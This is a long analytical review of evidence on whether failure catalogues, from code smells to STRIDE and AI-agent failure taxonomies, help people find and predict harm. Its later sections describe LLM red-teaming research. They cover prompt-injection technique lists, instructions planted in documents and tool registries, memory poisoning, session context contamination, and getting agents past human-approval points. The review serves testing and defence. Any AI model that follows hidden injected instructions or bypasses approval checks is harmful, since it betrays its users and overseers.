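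Cemri and colleagues also tested whether a list of failure types helps a model predict whether a finished run had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs. On TheoremQA, the smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.900 with no information about earlier failures and 0.900 to 0.925 with a list in its prompt. The larger scored 0.850 without a list and 0.825 to 0.858 with one. On the command-line tasks, neither model did better with a list than with no information. However, on TheoremQA, the smaller model did better with a list of about 2,000 tokens than with up to 40,000 tokens of old traces.

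The models then had to go through the list entry by entry, citing evidence for each failure, before predicting the outcome. On TheoremQA this lowered balanced accuracy by 0.13 to 0.24. The models found real flaws in successful runs and then predicted that those runs had failed. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of both successes and failures. If this check raises its accuracy on failures to 95% but lowers its accuracy on successes to 50%, its balanced accuracy falls from 0.90 to about 0.73.

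Beesetty's original judge also had to look for evidence of every category, and it also over-reported. Auditing a run category by category may still help someone who wants a list of possible flaws to investigate, but it is a poor way to decide whether the run failed.

### Category questions and evidence of broken rules

AgentRx, the method for finding the step where a failed run went wrong, allows a direct comparison between a checklist and evidence. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) define that step as the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. They tested the method on 170 failed runs that people had labelled with this step and one of nine failure categories.

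AgentRx first converts a trace into a standard format. A language model then writes rules for the agent to follow, based on the agent's tools, any company policy and what has happened so far in the run. For example, if a shop's agent says 11 types of T-shirt are available, a rule might require that number to match the data the agent received. The system checks the rules at each step, some with ordinary code and some with a language model, and logs each violation with its evidence. Finally, a model judge uses the trace and the log to choose the failure step and category.

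Barke and colleagues compared judges with and without the log and also tested a checklist that turns each category into a few yes-or-no questions. Even the basic judge saw the category names, so the experiment measures the value of the questions, not of the names.

| Type of agent | Failed runs | Names only | Names and questions | Names and evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (tau-bench) | 39 | 29.9% | 30.8% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
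| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 32.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 35.6% |
| Mixed tasks from older datasets | 45 | 51.9% | 55.6% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The table gives the share of runs in which each judge found the exact step, averaged over three attempts. On tau-bench, each judge made 117 judgements across those attempts. The basic judge was right in 35, the judge with the questions in 36 and the judge with the evidence in 50. Evidence also clearly helped on the mixed tasks. It made little difference on Flash, where the basic judge already did well, perhaps because those runs have a median length of only three steps.

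The judge didn't always use the right category when it was on the list. A third of the tau-bench failures occurred because the agent didn't have enough information about what the user wanted. The judge had a name and questions for this category but never assigned it correctly, with or without the evidence. It also used "failure to follow instructions" as a catch-all, though the evidence corrected some of those errors. When the agent had misunderstood the user's goal and made the wrong plan, the judge chose the right category 5.6% of the time with the questions and 61.1% when the evidence was added.

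Evidence can also mislead the judge. In one web task, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that assumption. AgentRx drew attention to a safety block much later in the run, and the judge identified the block as the cause of the failure. A log full of violations can have the same effect as a long checklist, because it presents the judge with many real problems that didn't cause the failure.

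The comparison doesn't hold the work constant either. A cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all its rules at once, cost $0.18 per run, against $0.05 for the basic judge, mostly because of the extra model calls to write the rules. Some of the improvement may come from this additional analysis rather than from presenting the result as evidence. It would be useful to compare AgentRx with a judge that reads the trace several times at the same cost.

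### The name, the second look or the evidence

In the best test of an agent with and without a list, Cemri and colleagues gave Claude Code 133 difficult questions about documents. Both conditions required it to check its work and repair any problems. The only difference was whether it checked against a list of 15 failures, which AdaMAST had built from 50 earlier transcripts. Claude Code answered 69 questions correctly with the list and 59 without it. It answered 20 questions correctly only with the list and 10 only without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

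The advantage also depended on how exact the answers had to be. When answers within 5% of the correct number counted as right, the scores were 85 and 84. The list may therefore have helped the agent avoid small numerical errors without helping it understand more of the questions. That would still be valuable in fields such as accounting, but it is a narrower benefit than the ten-question difference suggests.

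Asking reviewers to look for problems has the strongest support, mainly from the security reviews, in which most people missed problems they were capable of finding. It probably matters most when a reviewer or agent would otherwise be thinking about something else. A judge whose whole task is to find a failure is already looking for one, which may be why the extra questions in AgentRx had so little effect.

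Evidence and procedures seem to be the next most useful. They help readers who already know what to look for but not where it is or how to check for it. The inspection procedures and AgentRx's rules both turned a general category into a check that a reader could carry out on a particular document or trace. Neither experiment was perfectly controlled, but in both, the improvements were larger than those from checklists.

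The names probably have a small effect of their own when they fit the system and the reader understands them. MAST's gain of four tasks over free-text reflection and the gain of ten questions in the document test suggest this, as do the students' results with design patterns. But codes tied with prose, and right lists tied with wrong ones, so a large effect is unlikely in those uses. A short list adds little to an agent's prompt, so it may be worth including even for a small gain, provided the agent doesn't have to find evidence for every entry.

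A more decisive experiment would add a placebo list to the SWE-agent comparison. Every agent would pause at the same points and have the same number of repair attempts, but some would get an equally detailed list of failures from an unrelated kind of work. The experiment would also need many more tasks. Researchers would need about 560 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 60% to 68%, the gap between free-text reflection and MAST. That figure assumes separate tasks for each condition, and they would probably need fewer if every agent attempted the same ones.

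## Whether named categories pick out what does harm

A list of failures can help prevent harm only if the failures it names cause harm, or at least tend to precede it. To test this, researchers have to compare flagged cases with unflagged ones that are otherwise similar. Software researchers have made many such comparisons for code smells. Studies of AI agents have mostly covered only failed runs, so they can't show whether the named failures make harm more likely.

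### Faults in code with smells

*On the diffuseness and the impact on maintainability of code smells* (2017) compares classes with and without smells in 395 releases of 30 open-source projects, using 17,350 manually checked examples of 13 smells. Programmers changed the smelly classes more often, and those classes had more faults. Rahman, Joarder and colleagues (2023), in *Does Code Smell Frequency Have a Relationship with Fault-proneness?*, cite Khomh and colleagues for a similar earlier finding.

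*Are Multi-language Design Smells Fault-prone?* (Abidi, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) examined nine projects that combine Java with C or C++. Files with design smells were often more likely to have bugs, and the link was strongest for five smells. One was Unused Parameters, in which a function receives a value that it never uses. An unused value can hardly cause a bug by itself, so it is more likely a sign that somebody wrote or changed the code carelessly. A team can still use this smell to decide where to look for bugs, but deleting the unused values probably wouldn't prevent many.

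Other smells have a weaker record. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Some code smells have a significant but small effect on faults*, studied five of Fowler and Beck's less researched smells in Eclipse, ArgoUML and Apache Commons. The results varied from one program to the next:

| Smell | What it is | Link with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Switch Statements | Repeated branching on the type of a thing | None in any program |
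| Message Chains | Code that asks one object for another, then that one for a third, and so on | More faults in two programs, but fewer when the chains were in larger files |
| Data Clumps | Groups of values that keep appearing together | Fewer faults in Apache and Eclipse, more in ArgoUML |
| Middle Man | A class that mostly passes requests on to another | Fewer faults in ArgoUML only |
| Speculative Generality | Code for future needs that may never arise | Fewer faults in Eclipse only |

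Of the 15 combinations of code smell and program, three had more faults and four had fewer. All the significant effects Hall and colleagues found were small, under 10% on their measure. A team that treated all five smells as warnings of faults would have gained very little.

### Large files have more of everything

A long file has more room for both smells and faults, so the two can appear together even if neither causes the other. Suppose a program has 100 large files and 400 small ones:

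| | Files with a smell | Of these, faulty | Files without a smell | Of these, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large files | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Small files | 40 | 4 (10%) | 360 | 36 (10%) |
| All files | 100 | 34 (34%) | 400 | 56 (14%) |

Overall, files with a code smell are more than twice as likely to be faulty as files without one, but among files of similar size, the smell makes no difference. A team with time to inspect 100 files would find 34 faulty ones by choosing files with the smell and 50 by choosing large files, which it could identify without a catalogue.

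Size can also affect an analysis in less obvious ways. For each of 11 Java systems, Rahman and colleagues counted the classes with a given smell and the faults in those classes, then checked whether the two numbers rose together. For the Blob, the correlation was 0.67. But a system with 50 Blobs will usually have more faults in its Blobs than a system with five, even if Blobs are no worse than other classes.

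Adjusting for size can also hide real harm, because some smells are partly about size. If God Classes are hard to maintain because they are so big, the adjustment removes that effect. The adjusted result shows only whether a programmer can learn anything from the name that they couldn't learn from a line count. That seems the right question for judging a catalogue, since anyone can count lines.

A score can also be a very weak predictor of defects even when the worst-scoring files have far more of them than the best-scoring ones. CodeScene, a company that makes a tool for analysing code, scores files from 1 to 10, partly by the smells they contain. Its researchers reported in an earlier study that low-scoring files have 15 times as many defects as high-scoring ones. *Increasing, not Diminishing* (Borg, Pruvost and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46,211 files from 79 commercial projects, including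 the 39 from the earlier study. The score explained less than 4% of the variation in defects and less than 1% of the variation in development time.

Both findings can be true because very bad files are rare. In the original 39 projects, only 1.1% of files fell into the worst group, and the median file in the combined data had a perfect score and no defects. A terrible score therefore identifies a few risky files, but scores are of little use for predicting defects in the rest. Borg and colleagues, three of whom work for CodeScene, also note that they lacked data on several other likely influences on defects, so even the 15-fold difference may not be due to the smells.

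### Time spent on maintenance

Code smells are thought to do harm mainly by slowing later changes. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* by timing professional developers. Four companies had each built a web-based information system from the same specification, so the four versions did the same job with different designs. Six hired developers each carried out three maintenance tasks on one version and then repeated them on another. A plug-in recorded how long they spent on each file. The developers modified 298 of the 379 Java files.

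In these systems, files with code smells were on average about twice as long as files without them. Sjøberg and colleagues found that God Class and Feature Envy were both associated with significantly more time, but the associations weakened after they adjusted for file size. After they also adjusted for the number of changes developers made to the file, none of the 12 smells was associated with significantly more time, and Refused Bequest, in which a class uses little of what it inherits from another, was associated with less. A model with file size explained 38% of the variation in time, while a model with all 12 smells instead explained 36%.

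Sjøberg and colleagues conclude that reducing the amount of code and the number of changes may save more effort than refactoring smells. Their result on size supports reducing the amount of code, but the study is weaker evidence that smells are harmless. The four versions together had only 11 God Classes. The final estimate still linked God Classes to extra time, and its margin of error was wide enough to include a large increase.

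It is also unclear whether the study should have adjusted for the number of changes. Sjøberg and colleagues treat that number as a sign of how well the developer worked. But if a God Class is hard to understand, a developer may need several attempts to get a change right, and those attempts are part of the harm. Adjusting only for size is probably fairer. With that adjustment, Feature Envy was barely significant (p = 0.041), which is weak evidence in a study that tests 12 smells at once, and God Class wasn't significant (p = 0.10).

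Soh, Yamashita and colleagues (2016), in *Do Code Smells Impact the Effort of Different Maintenance Programming Activities?*, reanalysed the same recordings. They suspected that total time hid the effect, because a smell might slow down one kind of work and not another, so they separately modelled the time spent navigating between files (59%), reading (28%), editing (10%) and searching (2%). The table gives the share of the variation in time that each model explained. Every model also included the developer, the system version, and whether it was the developer's first or second round.

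| Time spent on | No file properties | With smells | With smells and size | With smells, size and number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work (Sjøberg and colleagues) | 15% | 36% | 42% | 58% |
| Editing | 1% | 26% | 29% | 61% |
| Navigating | 2% | 26% | 31% | 50% |
| Reading | 3% | 22% | 37% | 47% |
| Searching | 11% | 24% | 27% | 35% |

For editing, smells alone explained 25% of the variation and size alone 11%. Soh and colleagues also found that smells mattered more than size for navigating, while size mattered more for reading. This is plausible, since a long file takes a while to scroll through even if it is well designed, and developers have to move between files more often when a program is badly divided.

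The reply is weaker than it first seems. Once Soh and colleagues included the number of changes, which explained more than either smells or size, most of the smells' effects shrank or disappeared. Dropping all 12 smells from the full model of editing lowered the share of variation it explained only from 61% to 59%. God Class was still associated with more editing and navigating, but only at the usual 5% threshold. Testing 12 smells against four activities takes 48 tests, so two or three would be expected to pass that threshold by chance. The link between Feature Envy and searching was much stronger statistically, but developers spent very little of their time searching.

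Soh and colleagues point out that smells are visible before the work starts, while the number of changes is known only when it is over. That is a good reason to use smells when planning work on unfamiliar code. File size is also visible in advance, though, so smells are most useful where they add information that file size doesn't give, as they did for editing.

Harm can also be measured by the problems developers run into. The researchers interviewed the developers every day about their difficulties, and the developers never described those difficulties in terms of smells. Soh and colleagues cite an analysis of maintenance problems in which one design flaw, making classes depend on functions they don't use, was associated with more problems. Data Clumps were associated with fewer, even though developers spent longer editing files that contained them. Code with a smell can therefore take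 longer to edit without causing more problems.

### Understanding code with and without antipatterns

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by changing the code themselves. Politowski and colleagues combined experiments at three universities, in which 133 people, most of them students, answered questions about Java programs. Each participant worked on one program with an antipattern and a different program from which the researchers had removed it. The researchers recorded how long participants took, how many questions they answered correctly and how demanding they found the task.

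Results changed little with one Blob or one case of Spaghetti Code, in which a few objects have very long methods that run as a single process. With two Blobs or two cases of Spaghetti Code, participants took longer, got fewer answers right and reported more effort. In an earlier experiment, one Blob and one case of Spaghetti Code together also made code harder to understand.

This is better evidence of cause than any comparison of existing files, because the researchers created the difference between the two versions. The contrast between one antipattern and two is less certain. The tests of a single antipattern had 24 participants each, while the tests of two took place at other universities with other programs and more people. A moderate effect of a single Blob could have gone unnoticed. Splitting a Blob also makes the classes smaller, so the experiment supports the claim that Blobs do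 harm but can't show that the harm goes beyond the effect of their size.

### Why failed runs need a comparison group

Most catalogues of agent failures come from failed runs, and counting categories in failed runs alone can't show what caused the failures. If 90% of failed runs contain a needlessly repeated step, repetition may cause failure, or it may be just as common in successful runs. This matters in practice because successful runs often contain errors too. More than a third of the correct web research runs that Wang, Feng and colleagues studied contained an error. Cemri and colleagues also found real flaws in successful runs when they used models to check runs against a list.

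Counting errors only among failures can lead to the wrong conclusion. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates between language models. In a typical debate, several agents answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own for up to five rounds. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from different sources, giving the agents tools to retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Consensus errors, such as hasty agreement, also became rarer overall, but they appeared in a larger share of the debates that failed. Someone who read only the failed debates might have concluded that tools make agents agree too quickly.

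### What separates right debates from wrong ones

Pitre and colleagues built their catalogue from 3,211 failed debates. Unusually, they also looked for the same errors in 500 debates that ended in a correct answer. They compared these with 2,277 failed debates from the same six question sets, weighting the debates so that each set counted equally in both groups.

| Error | Correct debates | Failed debates |
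|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing: the agents keep a mistaken interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus: the agents agree without checking | 20% | 71% |
| Moderator or hierarchy failure: the agent in charge chooses badly or leaves a conflict unresolved | 12% | 43% |
| Oscillating consensus: the group keeps switching answers | 14% | 29% |
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
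| Any error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Any communication error | 35% | 18% |

Even among correct debates, 91.2% had at least one error. Mistakes in reasoning and in the use of evidence were equally common in correct and incorrect debates. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ in whether agents recover from their mistakes.

The figures don't yet establish that explanation. Persistent wrong framing has the largest gap partly because of what the name means. A group that misreads the question and never corrects itself will nearly always give a wrong answer. Calling this a cause of failure is somewhat circular, like defining a God Class as a class with many faults and then reporting that God Classes are faulty.

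The failed and correct debates were also labelled using different prompts. The prompt for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while the one for correct debates withheld the outcome and allowed the model to report no errors. A judge told that a group reached the wrong answer will more readily call its agreement premature. Communication errors were nearly twice as common in correct debates, which Pitre and colleagues attribute to minor issues that only the second prompt picked up. They therefore interpret only large gaps. They also checked their labels against human ones and found good agreement, but all 200 debates in that check were failures.

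The gap almost disappears in a smaller part of the same study that avoids most of these problems. To train an early-warning system, Pitre and colleagues collected 152 pairs of debates, each pair on the same question, with one debate ending in a correct answer and the other in a wrong one. A model labelled the debates without access to the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split nearly evenly between right and wrong ones. If the error had been 3.5 times as common in the wrong debates, as in the main comparison, about 104 of the 134 would have been wrong. Failures to resolve a disagreement and failures to recover after an agent answered "unknown" were also split nearly evenly.

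Blind labelling or the matching may explain the change. Question difficulty probably confounds results for debates as file size does for code, because harder questions lead to both more errors and more wrong answers. Comparing debates about the same question removes that influence. The definitions and the labelling model also changed, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Relabelling the failed debates without revealing their outcomes would be a useful start and should be cheap, since Pitre and colleagues estimate that a model's first summaries of all 3,211 cost $6 to $10.

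This also limits their early-warning system. It predicts premature consensus one round ahead with 60% precision and 69% recall, better than the model judge they tested. But if premature consensus is about as common in debates that reach the right answer as in those that don't, users can't infer from a warning that the answer is likely to be wrong.

The number of rounds in a debate, a much simpler signal, did predict whether the answer was right. By Pitre and colleagues' figures, debates that ended after one round were right about 82% of the time, and longer ones 46% of the time, presumably because agents agree quickly on easy questions. Like the number of lines in a file, the number of rounds is easy to count, so researchers should check whether a named error predicts failure any better.

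### Benchmark categories and recorded incidents

Categories can also fail by being about the wrong things. A model could do well on every category in a safety benchmark while people come to harm in ways that the benchmark never tests. Jiao and colleagues argue that this is happening to children, and they support the argument with the main failure they identified in each of their 1,331 incidents:

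| Type of failure | Incidents | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment and context | 779 (59%) | Breaking the norms of a setting (398), not complying with rules (227), encouraging overreliance or seeming misleadingly human (146) |
| Misuse | 297 (22%) | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 (15%) | Unreliable performance (128), made-up information (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 (4%) | Leaks of private information |

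If benchmarks mostly test model behaviour, they would seem to miss most of the harm, but this is an inference from Jiao and colleagues' own labels, because they did not match any actual benchmark's categories to the incidents. They also call their findings on types of failure provisional, because their raters agreed only moderately on those labels.

The gap may be smaller than the table suggests, because each incident is labeled only with the failure closest to the harm. When pupils in Spain used an app to make fake nude images of classmates, Jiao and colleagues recorded malicious use. They also note that the app would make such an image from a photo of any identifiable child. A benchmark could easily test whether an image model refuses such a request, so model testing could cover some of the harm listed under "misuse".

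The evidence for a mismatch is more convincing for harms that build up over time. In one case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that no single message in such a relationship has to break a safety rule, so a test that scores one reply at a time could pass all of them. Evaluators would need to test long conversations instead.

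Incident reports, like collections of failed runs, leave out the cases in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show whether a companion chatbot is riskier per user than a homework tutor. Sudden and shocking events are also more likely to be reported than slow ones. Jiao and colleagues' collection includes incidents involving robotaxis and video recommendations, which a chatbot benchmark was not meant to cover.

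For similar reasons, a category with no incidents may still be useful. More than a dozen of the codebook's types of harm to individuals have none, including stigmatization and desensitization. Reporters may not hear about those harms. "Anxiety / distress" is also empty, but the codebook has a separate type called "emotional distress", with 36 incidents. The two names probably cover nearly the same thing, and the raters used only one.

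A direct test would be to check whether models that score badly on a benchmark category later cause more of the matching harm per user. Researchers would need to know which model was involved in each incident and how many people use it. Jiao and colleagues did not record who built or deployed the systems, so their data can't yet be used for this test.

### Which categories earn their place

Among code smells, the evidence for predicting harm is strongest for the Blob, or God Class, and similar for Spaghetti Code. The experiments on comprehension suggest that several of these smells together make code harder to understand. A programmer could find many of the same classes by sorting files by length, so the names are more useful for explaining what is wrong than for finding it. The evidence for Feature Envy is weaker, though that smell may slow some kinds of work. Switch Statements, Middle Man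 and Speculative Generality did not predict faults in the three programs that Hall and colleagues studied, so there the names only described the code. Refused Bequest was associated with less work, so a team has little reason to look for it to save time.

*Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, reports broadly similar findings. Smells in a program's design are more consistently linked to faults than smells in single methods. The link between smells and directly measured effort is inconsistent once researchers control for other factors.

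No category of AI failure has yet passed a test as demanding as the one the Blob passed. Reasoning errors and errors in using evidence describe what happened in the debates but don't distinguish failed debates from successful ones. They could still be worth fixing, since it takes time and money for other agents to correct them. Persistent wrong framing separates the two groups well, but it is mostly another way of saying that the debate went wrong. Premature consensus is the most interesting category because someone could notice it before the debate ends, but the study's two comparisons give conflicting results for it.

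An experiment like the one on Blobs could settle that. Researchers would take debates in which the agents agreed too early, return to the round before the agreement, and require the agents to check their evidence before continuing. They would also replay the same debates from the same point without the check, because a language model often answers differently the second time. If the debates with the check ended correctly more often, premature consensus would be a failure worth detecting.

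## Red teaming from a list of known failures

A category that predicts harm poorly can still give a red teamer something to try. A list of known failures could help testers remember areas they would otherwise neglect, but it could also make testing worse if they stop looking for failures that aren't on it.

### Turning a list into a grid

Red teams often arrange a catalogue as a grid, with a row for each type of failure and a column for each system ability or testing method. Every test belongs to a cell, and an empty cell is a combination nobody has tried. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 rows for risks, such as hallucination and goal drift, and nine columns for abilities, such as reasoning and keeping tools to their intended use.

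Part of such a grid might look like this. The numbers are invented and give failures out of tests.

| Risk | Following instructions | Using tools | Working in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying instructions hidden in a document | 3 of 40 | 9 of 25 | Not tested |
| Making up facts | 12 of 60 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 20 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 4 of 50 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 40 |

The first row has 12 failures in 65 tests, but most come from tool use, which a simple list of risks wouldn't show. The row also has a gap because nobody has tried hidden instructions in other languages. The cell with no failures in two tests is hardly more informative than an empty one. A system that failed 20% of such tests would still pass both 64% of the time, so a grid should show the number of tests and not just a tick.

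Zhang and colleagues' grid has 108 cells, so even 1,000 tests spread evenly would give each cell only about nine. But the grid did reveal a gap in existing tests. When the team sorted results from three well-known safety benchmarks by ability, the original prompts had results for only three of the nine abilities in six of the seven models. The team's own search also had no result for self-correction in Claude.

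The search tries each risk once and then favours the risks that have produced failures. If *n* tests of a risk have produced *f* failures, the program draws a random number from Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1), a distribution of plausible failure rates for that risk. It then usually tests the risk with the highest number. The number will be near 0.5 for a risk with ten failures in 20 tests, and usually less than 0.2 for a risk with one failure in 20. For a risk with one test and no failure, it could be almost anything between 0 and 1, so the program keeps returning to that risk until there is more evidence.

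In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found nothing and the 13th found a failure. Of the 87 tests after the first 12, 58 targeted two of the twelve risks, leaving about three for each of the other ten. A search like this finds more failures with the same number of tests, but spreads them unevenly across the risks.

Zhang and colleagues found more failures this way than by replaying the benchmark prompts unchanged, for every model on which they could compare the two methods. But both methods started from the same labelled cases, so the comparison shows that adapting the tests helps, but not whether having a list does.

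The tester's skill also mattered a lot. In another experiment, seven models took turns writing tests for the same target from the same list. The target's failure rate averaged 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the tests and 58% when GPT-5.5 did. Each average covers seven runs, each with a different model as judge, so a single lenient judge can't explain the gap.

### Success rate and coverage

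Red teams usually report a success rate, the share of scenarios in which they made the system fail. A team can get a high rate by using one technique everywhere, so *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) also measures how many different techniques worked. The paper's program tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The program works from a published list of 34 techniques, and a technique counts as covered if it succeeds at least once.

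They compared two strategies against the same model, with up to 529 attempts per scenario:

| Strategy | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Keep adapting one attack that suits the benchmark | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| Go through the whole list, then rework the failures | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The list made the search broader but less successful. Adapting the one attack for a little longer broke 68.2% of the scenarios, and including those broken by the list-based search raised the total only to 70.6%. The list-based search found few additional weak scenarios, but it did find many more ways to break them. This helps developers who want varied training examples or who might otherwise fix one weakness and leave the others open.

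Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from another red-teaming program, ASPIRE. A search that only pursued earlier successes had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

Coverage in this sense can be low because the testers never tried a technique or because the system resisted it. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the list-based search tried every technique but broke only six of 97 scenarios, and those successes used nine techniques. Coverage was low mostly because the model was robust. A red team should therefore report which techniques it tried as well as which ones worked.

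Guiding a search with a list and then scoring it with the same list is also somewhat circular. To reduce this, Damianakis and Psounis had the successful attacks labelled from their text alone, regardless of the technique each attack was meant to use. They also compared programs after the same number of successes, since more successes give more chances to cover a technique. With 98 successes each, the list-based search covered 22.9 techniques on average and its best rival 20.4, a much smaller gap than the 31 to 22 in the full results.

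The rival method did as well or better over the full set of scenarios on a measure of textual variety that doesn't use the list. The list-based search was ahead on the scenarios that the benchmark's own attack couldn't break. The list probably broadened the search, but by less than the count of techniques suggests.

### Structured instructions for human testers

Human red teamers can also work from a grid. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 red teamers instructions that a program had assembled from lists. Each set specified a rule to try to make the model break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. Some also specified a demographic group to target. The red teamers chose their own topics and produced 8,360 conversations.

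Combining the lists showed that the model's rate of hateful or stereotyped output differed by race and gender together, with higher rates for some groups of non-White women. Separate lists would have missed this because the rate didn't differ significantly by race alone or by gender alone.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared their conversations with two earlier red-teaming collections, one from Anthropic and one from an event at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Testers in both had more open-ended instructions. A fourth collection contained conversations that ordinary users had flagged because they disliked the model's behavior. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each collection and grouped them by similarity into 20 topics. The table shows five of these topics.

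| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% |

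The structured instructions clearly steered people towards the intended subjects. They didn't make the search broader, at least by a simple measure. The three largest topics account for 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Weidinger and colleagues similarly conclude that STAR gives more control over where people look without more clustering.

About 44% of the users' complaints concerned the first two topics in the table, which made up at most 1.3% of any red-teaming collection. The gap doesn't measure how much harm the red teams missed, because users also flag answers that are merely unhelpful, and the STAR testers couldn't upload files as users of some products can. But neither a list nor open instructions led testers to the topics users complained about most often.

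The comparison isn't an experiment, since the collections came from different people testing different models. Judging success was also difficult. A list may help people decide where to look without making them agree on what they found, and STAR's raters agreed with an alpha of only 0.47 on whether the model had broken a rule.

Weidinger and colleagues limited the instructions to five elements because people can only keep so much in mind, but programs can handle longer lists. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates tests for 314 categories of risk. It divides a category such as hate speech into more specific situations and writes tests for each. The team found these tests as diverse as those in benchmarks that people had compiled. The program also reads recent research and adds new attack methods to its library, but it still depends on people for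 the risk categories.

### Threats missed with the list in hand

Software security has long had a similar method. Microsoft's STRIDE is a list of six types of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst first draws a diagram of the system's users, processes, data stores and data flows. A grid then shows which threats apply to each of these four kinds of part, with 14 of its 24 cells marked. Each marked cell leads to a checklist of more specific threats.

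*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how many threats people miss when they use this list. In the first two years of the study, ten teams of master's students analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers. Two experts then worked out which threats in the catalogue applied and checked the teams' reports.

The average team found 21.1 threats, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 that were wrong. Individual teams found between 13% and 96% of the applicable threats, and teams that spent more time did not find more. The best team found 53 of 55, but it had drawn the smallest diagram and reported 15 incorrect threats, more than any other team.

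Every threat the teams missed was in the catalogue they were using, because the experts counted only those threats. Listing a threat evidently doesn't ensure that people will consider it properly. The students' inexperience may be part of the reason, although they had three lectures on the subject. Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had no more than two hours of training.

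The true share of missed threats could be even higher. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so a team that found a real threat outside it would have been marked wrong. The study also had no group working without the list, so it can't show whether STRIDE helped. Some later experiments, such as *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), compare versions of the method with each other. They can show which version works better, but not what the list adds.

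The order in which people work may matter as much as the list. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of analysing threats in an industrial case study. People who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. A coverage score that weights every cell equally could favour the second group, even if the first found the more important threats.

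### Failures that were not on the list

Microsoft's catalogue of agent failures shows how quickly a list can become incomplete. The company based its 2025 version on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling with other companies and its own early experience. In June 2026, after a year of red teaming deployed agents, Microsoft added seven categories.

Several of the additions reflect changes in technology. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into products, so the new list includes attacks that use what the agent sees. Agents had also begun to take descriptions of tools from public registries, where an attacker can plant instructions. Another addition, goal hijacking, divides an old category more finely. The 2025 list covered attackers who take control of an agent but didn't separate out those who only redirect its goal. Microsoft also reports that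 its testers found failures that nobody had anticipated.

The 2025 list was careful but needed substantial additions after about 14 months. It evidently didn't stop the testers from noticing other failures, and it already included the main ones. The failure they exploited most consistently, getting an agent past the point where a person is supposed to approve its actions, was on the list. So was memory poisoning, which they also saw often.

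The revision can't show how much the old list missed, because Microsoft doesn't say how many systems it tested or how many failures fell outside the list. It also can't show whether testers without a list would have found the new failures sooner. The frequent success with listed failures is hard to interpret too, since people tend to find more of what they are looking for.

The revision also shows how a completed grid can mislead. In one of the new categories, session context contamination, an attacker introduces material early in a long session that biases the agent's later decisions, although no single step looks suspicious. Microsoft warns that testing the model alone won't reveal this. A team could run hundreds of such tests and mark the category as covered, yet learn almost nothing about the failure.

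### When a list becomes a script

The way an organisation uses a list can also narrow a search. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They report that defenders who see a list of risks in advance often strengthen the system against those risks, which makes the listed categories less useful for testing. In their view, such lists can turn from flexible guides into "rigid scripts".

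Defenders who prepare for listed risks may be doing what the list's makers hoped for. This becomes a problem if they block only the particular tests they expect, or if nobody looks beyond the list. The example from Ren and colleagues is a little different from following a script. A manager told one tester not to use any strategy already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. Such a rule turns the list into a set of things not to test, so a known weakness could survive because everyone believes someone else has dealt with it.

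Two other accounts fit the idea of a script better. One tester received four to five thousand sensitive keywords, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would produce those keywords. Another worked in a team of four that divided up a keyword list and discussed only the assigned words.

The lists were only part of the problem. Some interviewees said that managers pressed them to let the defenders win, and many organisations began red teaming only after they had built the product. Under those conditions, testers might find little with any method. Ren and colleagues themselves recommend using risk taxonomies and bringing in outsiders to find blind spots.

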